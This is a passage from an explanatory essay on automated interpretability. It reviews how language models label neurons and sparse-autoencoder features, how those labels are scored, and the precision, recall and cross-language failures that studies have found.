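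A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description or that the tool failed to find one. The tool probably missed a simple description for some of the low-scoring neurons. OpenAI found that people wrote better labels than GPT-4. It also found that scores rose when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

Lee and colleagues improved labels just by changing the layout of the examples. The original prompt listed every token with its activation, which made the text hard to read and four times as long. They instead gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated labels without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating rose from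 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the layout made no significant difference. Scores on random neurons stayed low with either prompt, so layout can't be the main problem.

Bills and colleagues also tried labelling directions instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had the explainer label it, and adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the simulator's predictions better. Repeating these steps gave an average score of 0.718. This supports the idea that single neurons are often the wrong unit to label, but some of the improvement comes from adjusting the direction to fit its label.

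### Choosing the most informative description

An earlier tool for image networks had a way to favour specific labels over vague ones. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) presented the tool, MILAN, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. MILAN takes the 15 images that fire a neuron most strongly and marks the regions where the neuron fired. It then looks for the description d that has the highest *pointwise mutual information* with this set of regions, E:

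pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for a neuron chosen at random. A description scores high if people would use it much more often for this neuron than for neurons in general.

One of the researchers' examples is a neuron that fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Suppose people would describe its regions as "outdoor scenes" with probability 0.10 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.02, while for neurons in general the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0001. "Outdoor scenes" is the more likely description, but it is only twice as likely as usual, while "grass near animals" is 200 times as likely and so becomes the label.

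In practice, the formula produced awkward phrases because it penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied log p(d) by 0.2 and compared only 50 candidates that were already likely descriptions of the regions. In the invented example, the multiplier reverses the result, with "outdoor scenes" now scoring −1.70 and "grass near animals" −2.07 (using natural logarithms). Any multiplier below about 0.26 would favour the vaguer label, so how specific a label is can depend on a setting that its reader doesn't see.

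MILAN estimates both probabilities with models trained on human descriptions. Paid workers, three per neuron, described what the marked regions had in common for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. The tool therefore has trouble with things these descriptions don't cover. *CoSy* (2024), a later study of how to evaluate such labels, also points out this limitation. For one neuron, a person wrote "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and MILAN wrote "noodle dishes".

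The labels were still useful for finding neurons. In one test, Hernandez and colleagues audited image classifiers trained on pictures in which faces had been blurred to protect privacy. They searched the labels for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", then inspected every neuron the search turned up, so a wrong label couldn't inflate the count. They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on ordinary pictures. Some seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. The search could still have missed face neurons that had other labels.

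In another test, they used labels to edit a network. They trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct answer written in a corner, and tested it on pictures with a random answer written there. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers chose the number of deletions without using the misleading pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

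The improvement depended on more than the labels. The researchers had first removed each candidate neuron by itself to measure how much the classifier needed it on normal pictures, and they deleted the least important ones first. But when they ranked all neurons this way and ignored the labels, accuracy improved by less than one point, so the labels evidently helped to identify neurons that were reducing accuracy.

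### Labelling millions of features

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2023 procedure to sparse autoencoders with millions of features. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through two language models and recorded the features' activations. For each feature, an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after each excerpt. The researchers estimated that labeling a million features this way costs $200.

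Features that didn't fire anywhere in the 10 million tokens never reached the explainer. In an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, these made up 15% of features on average, but only 1% when the texts were closer to the SAE's training data. Excerpt length also limits what a label can capture. A 32-token excerpt won't include something mentioned 200 tokens earlier, so Paulo and colleagues expected their labels to be poor for features that depend on such distant context.

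They also compared labels written from the strongest examples with labels written from a wider range. The strongest examples gave concise, specific labels that worked less well on texts where the feature fired weakly. The wider range gave labels that covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to mean much. If the researchers had tested only on the strongest examples, as earlier studies often did, they would have missed the specific labels' weakness.

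Their prompt instructs the explainer to describe concisely what the examples have in common and lets it leave out uninformative ones. This seems reasonable, since some excerpts will be noise. But for the plural-noun neuron N, an excerpt with "news" might look uninformative among 39 ordinary plurals, and the label would then omit the one example that a reader looking for faults would want to see.

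Others have applied the original prompt to SAE features with few changes. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is a version adapted for newer explainers such as GPT-4o. Its recent labels on the public website include "the beginning of a new text or document".

### Detection and fuzzing

Checking the labels is the main expense when there are millions of features. A simulator has to predict a feature's activation on every token, although an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that a good label should mainly let someone tell when a feature is active, so they replaced the predictions with yes-or-no questions.

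In *detection*, a judge model reads the label and a whole text and answers whether the text fires the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text carry marks, and the judge answers whether the marks are on the tokens that fire the feature. The researchers estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 70B as the judge:

| Method | What the judge returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
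| Simulation, one token at a time | A number for every token | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | A number for every token | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | Yes or no for each text | $676 |
| Detection | Yes or no for each text | $588 |

The faster kind of simulation also needs the probabilities that the judge assigns to tokens in its prompt, which companies with the leading closed models don't provide. By these estimates, checking a label costs about 30 times as much as writing it, even with detection.

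Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. The label "the word stop" might do well on fuzzing for the feature that fires only in "don't stop", because it identifies the right token. It would do worse on detection if some inactive texts contained "stop" in other phrases. A low detection score with a high fuzzing score can mean that a label has the right word but the wrong context.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore agreed with people about as well as simulation did, although they need less compute.

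A good detection score is weak evidence of how often the feature fires on ordinary texts that fit its label. The main tests in the study used 100 texts that fired a feature and 100 that didn't. Suppose the judge is right about 90 of each, for an accuracy of 90%. According to the researchers, less than 0.01% of texts fire a given SAE feature, or fewer than 100 in a million. At the same error rates, the judge would correctly accept at most about 90 of those and wrongly accept about 100,000 others. Fewer than one in a thousand of the texts it accepted as fitting the label would fire the feature.

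### Training a model to write labels

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce returned to neurons and tried to get better labels by having an explainer write several candidates for each one, varying the examples each time. They scored every candidate by simulation, mostly on the new texts that activated the neuron most strongly, and kept the best.

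Candidate labels for the same neuron could differ widely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text in several languages, including a legal notice in capital letters. Its five candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. The highest-scoring candidate, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A tool that generated only one candidate could easily have published the label that scored 0.01, and readers could not have told from its wording that it was a poor match.

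Writing and scoring so many candidates is expensive, so Choi and colleagues trained smaller models for both jobs. They fine-tuned a simulator on labels paired with real activations. They also had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it to produce the highest-scoring one directly. The trained explainer did as well with 50 candidates per neuron as the untrained one would with an estimated 150. The researchers then used it to label all 458,752 neurons of this type in the Llama model, keeping the best of 25 candidates for each, at about $0.046 per neuron.

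These neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, and the researchers labelled the two ends separately. One neuron has high activations on mentions of the East Coast and the eastern Sierra, and strongly negative activations on places around Seattle and Portland. A tool that counted only high values as firing would have missed the response to Seattle and Portland.

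On 100 random neurons, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could also check drafts against the simulator, but wrote only about three per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The result therefore shows that the tool is good at finding high-scoring labels relative to its cost, but is weaker evidence that it understands neurons better than a person does.

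The same labels scored much lower when the researchers used an untrained Llama 70B as the simulator, averaging 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. A simulation score therefore depends on both the label and the simulator, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. Choi and colleagues also warned that a trained simulator might learn links between wording and activations that people wouldn't recognise, and so give high scores to labels that are less useful to a human reader. Human judges have biases too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which used crowd workers in its tests, acknowledges that they often make mistakes and may prefer simple descriptions to ones that require expert knowledge.

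### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test a labelling tool on activation patterns they invented themselves. Bills and colleagues made 19 such patterns, called "neuron puzzles", each following a rule its author had in mind. Because these patterns have design intent, a label can be wrong about what the author meant as well as about the activations.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a larger test of this kind, for a tool called SASC. Its developers built artificial modules that each respond to a text according to how close its meaning is to a chosen phrase, such as one about sarcasm. SASC found the right description for 88% of the modules, and for about 67% when the developers gave it fewer texts or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspected that these figures were too high, because SASC drew its texts from the same dataset the phrases came from. The modules were also easier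 to describe than many real neurons, because each was built to match a short description.

### What the explainer doesn't get

To label a trained neuron, the explainer usually gets only texts and activations, not the weights or any record of the training. Designers can choose to provide more. Bills and colleagues also tried explanations based on weights, and some later tools let a model run its own experiments before it chooses a label.

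The usual choice limits how well a label can describe purpose. The four versions of N compared earlier, from the original to the hand-written copy, differ in their effects or origins, but they all fire on the same texts with the same activations. An explainer given only those texts and activations has no basis for labelling the versions differently, and "plural nouns" would get the same simulation, detection and fuzzing scores for each.

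## How often is a confident label wrong?

A label written from texts and activations can't describe a part's origin or effects, but it should at least describe when the part fires. It can get this wrong in two ways. It *overreaches* if it covers texts on which the part doesn't fire, and it has an *omission* if the part fires on texts that it doesn't cover. Suppose neuron N is labeled "plural nouns". The label overreaches if N stays inactive after "children", and it has an omission if N fires after "news".

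Researchers measure these errors with two fractions. *Precision* is the share of covered texts that fire the part, so overreach lowers it. *Recall* is the share of firing texts that the label covers, so omissions lower it. If a label covers 10 texts, 8 of which fire the part, and the part also fires on 8 other texts, precision is 8/10 and recall is 8/16.

### The first strict test

Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured both in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They tested only labels that looked good, drawing 300 neurons at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than the thousand or so that OpenAI reported.)

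The researchers built two sets of sentences for each label. To find overreach, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that the label covers and had it write a sentence using each one. To find omissions, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They then checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

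Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average a neuron stayed inactive on 36% of the sentences its label covered. The labels did contain information, since they scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons. The recall figure depends on the mix of sentences in the test, so it doesn't mean that half of a neuron's firing on ordinary text fell outside its label. The researchers also counted any activation above zero as firing, which probably revealed more omissions than a stricter threshold would have.

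Some of the errors were systematic. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it didn't fire on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, such as "negligible" with "drastic". At least 6 of 100 labels they inspected had this fault. Anyone using the neuron to find passages that play down a problem would also collect passages that exaggerate one.

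Such labels can score above 0.8 because random texts rarely expose overreach, as with "the word stop". Huang and colleagues calculated how rarely. OpenAI's score came from ten excerpts per neuron, five that fired it strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If a share n of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is

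1 − (1 − n)⁵

With one excerpt in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a label that is wrong about half of what it covers can get a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, higher simulation scores were not associated with better precision and recall (correlation −0.1), though all the scores were in the narrow range between 0.8 and 1.

The researchers also tested whether labels could identify the neurons that a model uses for a task. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". They replaced Canada with another country in this sentence, recorded the activations of neurons with location labels, and inserted those values while the model processed the original sentence. If these neurons carry the location, the model should name the other country's capital. Similar tasks covered numbers, verbs, names of people, time expressions and plurals. Together with locations,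 these concepts accounted for 27% of the labels.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled for numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons the researchers chose by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words. Replacing a single neuron never changed the answer on any task. Replacing every neuron in a layer often did, so the layer contained the information, but it was spread over hundreds of neurons. A label could therefore correctly describe when a neuron fires without helping researchers choose which neuron to edit.

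These figures describe labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for a model from 2019, so they aren't an error rate for current tools. Many tools now label SAE features, show the explainer a wider range of examples, or write several candidate labels and keep the best, any of which could reduce errors. But the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the random excerpts also affects newer tests, including detection when it uses randomly chosen texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

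### Random texts and near misses

Testing labels on random non-firing texts favours broad labels. Suppose a feature fires only on offers of free delivery, and a judge model tests the labels "online shopping" and "offers of free delivery" on 100 firing passages and 100 random non-firing ones. "Online shopping" fits every firing passage and perhaps 4 of the non-firing ones, so the judge classifies about 196 of the 200 passages correctly with this label. "Offers of free delivery" fits none of the non-firing passages, but the judge misses 5 firing passages with unusual wording, such as "postage is on us", and so classifies only 195 correctly.

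Researchers can repeat the test with *near misses*, passages where the feature doesn't fire even though they resemble those where it does. In this example, the near misses might be return policies, discount codes and express shipping prices.

| Label | Firing passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Accuracy, random test | Near misses accepted | Accuracy, near-miss test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
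| "online shopping" | 100 | 4 | 98% | 90 | 55% |
| "offers of free delivery" | 95 | 0 | 97.5% | 10 | 92.5% |

On random passages, the worse label, "online shopping", scores slightly higher, so a tool that writes several candidate labels and keeps the highest-scoring one would publish it.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) identified overly broad labels as a problem with existing tools. They proposed testing labels on sentences that don't make the feature fire but are similar to ones that do. They reported that these sentences refuted labels more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods. They also had a tool revise its labels repeatedly and write them in a format with separate components.

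Near misses are much rarer in ordinary text than in a near-miss test. The 55% in the table shows that the label's boundary is in the wrong place, but it doesn't measure how often a reader would encounter the mistake.

Near misses also help when a feature responds to something that usually accompanies the labelled concept. A feature that seems to detect reasoning might respond to words such as "therefore", which are common in arguments but also appear in other text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test for this by inserting tokens into text to see whether they are enough to activate the feature, and by having a language model help find counterexamples.

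### When a part rarely fires

Very rare SAE features can have good detection scores and still fire on few of the texts that fit their labels. Low precision is also a problem for parts that fire more often. Suppose a part fires on 1 passage in 100, and its label is right for 95% of the passages where the part fires and 95% of the rest. Among 10,000 passages, the part fires on 100, and the label fits 95 of them. The label also fits 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The part therefore fires on only 95 of the 590 passages that fit its label, a precision of about 16%.

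In general, if p is the share of passages that fire the part, t the share of firing passages that the label covers and f the share of non-firing passages that it covers, then

precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The label is good for interpreting the part once it has fired but bad for predicting whether it will fire. Someone who sees the part fire can be fairly confident that the passage fits the label, because this is true of 95 of the 100 passages that make it fire. But suppose the label is "financial fraud" and a company uses the part as a fraud alarm. The part would stay inactive on 495 of the 590 passages that fit the label, so the alarm would miss 84% of them.

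In this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to raise precision to 50%, and to about 0.1% to raise it to 90%. A test with 100 non-firing passages can't confirm either value of f. If f is 1%, the label still has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of fitting none of them, so a label that fits none could still have a precision of only 50%.

### The same sentence in another language

Labels can also fail on kinds of text that the explainer was never given. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this on labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features that researchers use. The features came from SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma-3-27B.

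The test uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian, and had a language model write paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected.

Karne then selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept only those whose labels described a subject rather than a spelling or a language. If the label "diseases and conditions" is right about such a feature, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. Karne counted each failure to fire as a miss:

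| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, features missed Serbian text about four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script, though the two versions differ only in their letters. One feature labelled "Muslim" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about Muhammad's visits to a cave, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

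Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that were rare in training. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. These shares fit the order of the miss rates, but the study didn't test the explanation directly.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Karne chose features because they fired on English and Russian, which gave those languages an advantage. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. This selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The study also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired in the middle and then stopped would count as a miss. When one feature doesn't fire on a sentence, a related feature may fire instead. The label tests covered three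 languages, one family of models and one source of labels.

Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, so a reader comparing the two would usually have found nothing wrong. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58% of cases. The other cases are better evidence of omission than of overreach, because the feature had fired on English and Russian versions of a sentence that its label didn't fit. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Karne did this check alone and knew which script each feature had missed, so the percentages are rough.

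A better explainer model may not help much here. Neuronpedia had labels from both Claude Sonnet and the cheaper Gemini Flash Lite, and the Cyrillic disadvantage in layer 53 was almost the same for both (1.35 and 1.36). Karne proposes giving explainers examples from several languages, or marking features that respond differently to equivalent sentences, but hasn't tested either.

### What human raters found

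Language models did much of the judging in these tests, but for *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid people to judge labels for image networks. They used each of five methods to label 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, which gave 1,000 labels. Workers saw a label with 15 images at a time and marked the images that matched it. The researchers then estimated how well these marks correlated with the neuron's activations over their whole range, including images on which it barely fired.

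Rare concepts make human judgments unreliable too. The workers were wrong about 23% of the time. If a label describes 50 images in a collection of 50,000, workers with that error rate would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore collected three judgments per image and combined them with an image model's output to estimate the probability that the concept was present. They also used that model to choose the 180 most informative images for each label, and corrected for the selection. This reduced the estimated cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

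The best method had an average correlation of 0.21, and the other four averaged between 0.10 and 0.15. When the researchers left the image model out of the estimate and relied on the workers' marks, the best method scored only 0.13 on one network and 0.10 on the other. The scores are low partly because a label either applies to an image or doesn't, while activations vary in strength, so even a good label would normally score below 1. But a correlation of 0.21 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in activation.

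The best method was the only one designed to fit the full range of activations. Two newer methods, which use language models to write labels, did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the newer methods' focus on the images that produce the strongest activations, which made the labels too specific. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found that labels for language-model features were too broad. The two findings are compatible, because an explainer that sees only the strongest examples can miss the weaker ones, while testing on random texts that don't activate the feature does little to penalise broad labels.

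Labels with low correlations can still help researchers find neurons. In another experiment, the researchers looked for neurons that could recognise ten everyday image categories the network hadn't been trained on. For each category, they chose the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name. With labels from the best method, the chosen neuron was more active on a random image from the category than on a random other image 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

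The study covered neurons in late layers of image networks, so its numbers don't transfer directly to language models. Oikarinen and colleagues think methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, because the strongest examples may describe those features more completely.

### Functions with a known purpose

The benchmark *FIND* (2023), by Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, tests descriptions against a known purpose, as OpenAI's neuron puzzles do. People designed its functions, so each comes with a description of what it is meant to do. Some functions work on numbers and others on text, and some include complications such as noise. A language model can run a function on inputs it chooses, then describe it without access to the code. The researchers found that such models could sometimes work out a function's structure, but tended to capture its overall behaviour and miss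 local details.

A model that tests the web shop's delivery function with orders of 20, 40, 60 and 80 euros will correctly find that large orders get free delivery. But it will miss the bug at exactly 50 euros unless it tests that amount.

Success on such a benchmark is only partial evidence that a tool will work on trained networks. A trained neuron may have no short description, unlike these functions or SASC's modules, and its inputs are much more varied than a designer's test cases. The artificial functions also do what their descriptions say, apart from complications their designers added deliberately, so recovering the behaviour is nearly the same as recovering the purpose. That isn't true of the delivery function. Failure is stronger evidence, since a tool that misses details in simple designed functions will probably miss them in trained ones too.

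### Why the wording gives no warning

The wording of a label is poor evidence of its accuracy. An explainer model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so it can write fluently even about excerpts that have little in common. A typical tool also requires it to give one short description of every part, including parts it can't describe well. A programmer who doesn't understand some code may warn the next reader with a comment such as "not sure why this is needed", but a label such as "days of the week" has the same form whether the evidence for it was overwhelming or it was just the explainer's best guess.

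Vague wording makes errors harder to find. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". They also cite the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron fires on a question mark, "sentence-ending punctuation" fits but "specifically periods" doesn't, unless "specifically" only meant "especially". If a programmer had written those words in a code comment, a reader could ask her which she meant. Asking the explainer model would produce only another guess from the same excerpts, because the model had no prior information about the neuron.

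Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, instead of English. A rule such as "fires on any word that begins with 'an'" has definite consequences that a computer can check. In their study, labels about spelling and other aspects of form had higher precision than the rest, at 0.78 compared with 0.62. But it is hard to write a formal rule for a subject such as "emergency preparedness".

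A directory could also show the evidence next to each label. Precision and recall on near misses, the languages tested and a few counterexamples would be more useful than a single score, since the simulation scores above 0.8 didn't indicate which labels were more accurate. The entry for the GPT-2 XL neuron would then read "days of the week, mostly after 'on'; also fires on 'Google' and 'Facebook'", and a reader would know not to use it as a detector of dates.

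## Does a label say what a part does, or only when it responds?

Even a fuller label such as "days of the week, mostly after 'on'" only describes when a neuron fires. To understand what the neuron is for, a reader also needs to know how its output affects the rest of the network, which can be quite different from what makes it fire.

An explainer model given the texts on which the hypothetical neuron N fires will label it "plural nouns". But N also makes "are" more probable, and if it does the same for "were" and "have", an explainer given only these words would label it "plural verbs". Both labels are correct. Someone searching a text for plurals needs the noun label, but someone who wants to know why the model writes "The news are" needs both.

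*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but whose output promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest that the feature promotes "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". A user who saw only a label such as "business competition" might turn the feature up to get more text about markets, but would get text about war.

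### Three sources for a label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence a tool can give the explainer. *MaxAct*, the usual kind, consists of the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *VocabProj* uses the model's weights to list the words the feature promotes or suppresses. *TokenChange* forces the feature on and records which words become more or less likely.

VocabProj relies on the way a language model scores possible next words. The layers share a running list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a large table of weights, the *unembedding matrix*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A feature is also a list of numbers that the model can add to the stream, so VocabProj puts the feature through the same multiplication:

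w = W_U · LayerNorm(v_f)

Here v_f is the feature's list of numbers, LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies before scoring, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and w holds one score per token. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, N adds (1, 2) to it, and W_U has (1, 1) for "are", (0.5, 1) for "were" and (−1, 0) for "is". Without the rescaling, N's scores are 3 for "are", 2.5 for "were" and −1 for "is". The explainer gets the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, and the model doesn't have to process any text.

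TokenChange does need some text, though only 32 random passages of 32 tokens. The researchers ran the model on them once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high activation, then averaged the change in each token's score. This average includes indirect effects, which VocabProj misses because it treats N's contribution as if it went straight to the output. For example, if N also drives a later neuron that lowers the score of "is", TokenChange includes that reduction.

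| Method | What the explainer gets | Likely label for N |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | Texts on which N fires most strongly | "plural nouns" |
| VocabProj | Words that N's output weights promote or suppress most | "plural verbs" |
| TokenChange | Words whose scores change most when N is forced on | "plural verbs" |

### Testing both answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the methods on about 12,000 neurons and SAE features from four language models. They gave each label two tests.

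For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the part and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the part's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is easy enough that "Days of the week" would probably pass it, despite the errors Huang and colleagues found.

For the output test, the researchers forced the feature on at several strengths while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", producing 12 short texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random, then gave a judge model the label and all three sets of texts. The label passed if the judge picked the set from the labeled feature, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

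MaxAct labels did better on the input test, while VocabProj and TokenChange labels did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Writing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest simulation score, as Choi and colleagues did at Transluce, improved the input results, but the labels still lagged on the output test. Selecting for that score might even worsen the output results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions.

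Labels that combined all three kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. For Gemma-2, a small model from Google, they improved on the best single method by 6–10%. They did well on the output test because they contain information about outputs that MaxAct labels lack. More surprisingly, they also beat MaxAct at describing what fires a feature, except for Llama neurons, where Transluce's labels stayed slightly ahead. The combined labels probably did better on this input test because many features promote words related to the ones that fire them, so a list of promoted words helps the explainer interpret an ambiguous set of texts.

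The researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 SAE features by hand, and the results support this explanation. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, the promoted words expressed a broader version of the concept in the texts. For 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, as with the war feature, and for 13% they had no clear connection. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

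How the evidence was combined also affected the results. Giving the explainer all the raw material at once usually worked better on the input test, while joining the finished labels worked better on the output test. Having a language model merge the labels into one smooth summary gave worse results on both. A joined label such as "fires on business competition; promotes 'war'" is more accurate than the smooth summary, though perhaps less pleasant to read, and it separates two claims that need different evidence.

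Output labels still often fail. For features in the model's MLP layers, which contain the neurons discussed here, even good methods passed the output test only about 45–50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy. Their output methods also depend on the vocabulary, so they may struggle with features that no list of words expresses well, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

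Output methods can label "dead" features, which never fired in the texts a tool collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them from Gemma-2 and used the words each feature promotes or suppresses to construct prompts that might activate it. They succeeded with 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so many of these features may still contribute little when the model processes ordinary text.

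### Labels from weights alone

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) relies more heavily on weights and uses no explainer model. It treats an SAE feature as two lists of numbers. The *encoder* list determines what the feature reads from the residual stream, and so when it fires. The *decoder* list is what the feature writes back. Comparing the encoder list with the model's numerical representation of each input token shows which tokens should make the feature fire. Multiplying the decoder list by the unembedding matrix, as VocabProj does, shows which tokens the feature promotes.

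The resulting word lists are sometimes easy to interpret. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "perfect", "flawless" and the Spanish "perfección". A third promotes "trusted" but also "distrust" and "mistrust", so a reader can infer its subject from the list but not whether the feature makes the model more trusting.

To count such features, Liu and Deng classed a feature as "semantic" if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.01% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B met this definition for promoted tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. In the same model, features that recognised particular input tokens were very common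 in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. They set each of the three thresholds at the median of one layer, so half the features in that layer passed each measure by design. If the measures were unrelated, 12.5% would pass all three, and if they ranked the features identically, 50% would. The changes from layer to layer are more reliable, because the pattern for promoted tokens barely changed when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds. A feature can also have a meaning but fail the definition. For example, one that promotes "nurse", "hospital" and "prescription" would score poorly on spelling.

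Liu and Deng then checked whether the word lists predicted the features' effects. For 100 semantic features in each layer they tested, they took the text on which the feature fired most strongly, set the feature to zero and measured the change in the score of its top token. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic feature of similar size that fired at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic features. This is good evidence that the lists describe something the features do, at least when they fire most strongly. Removing a feature would presumably change less on text where it fires weakly.

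Many features without a clear word list also have large effects, but on *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. At each position, the model computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* at every position it can look back to. The better a key matches, the more information the model takes from that position. To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model needs information from the word "keys" when it reaches "cabinet". A feature that fires on "keys" might help by changing the attention key at that position so that it better matches the query at "cabinet". The feature would then contribute to the choice of "are" without promoting any verb. A MaxAct label for it might be "plural nouns", and VocabProj might return a meaningless list.

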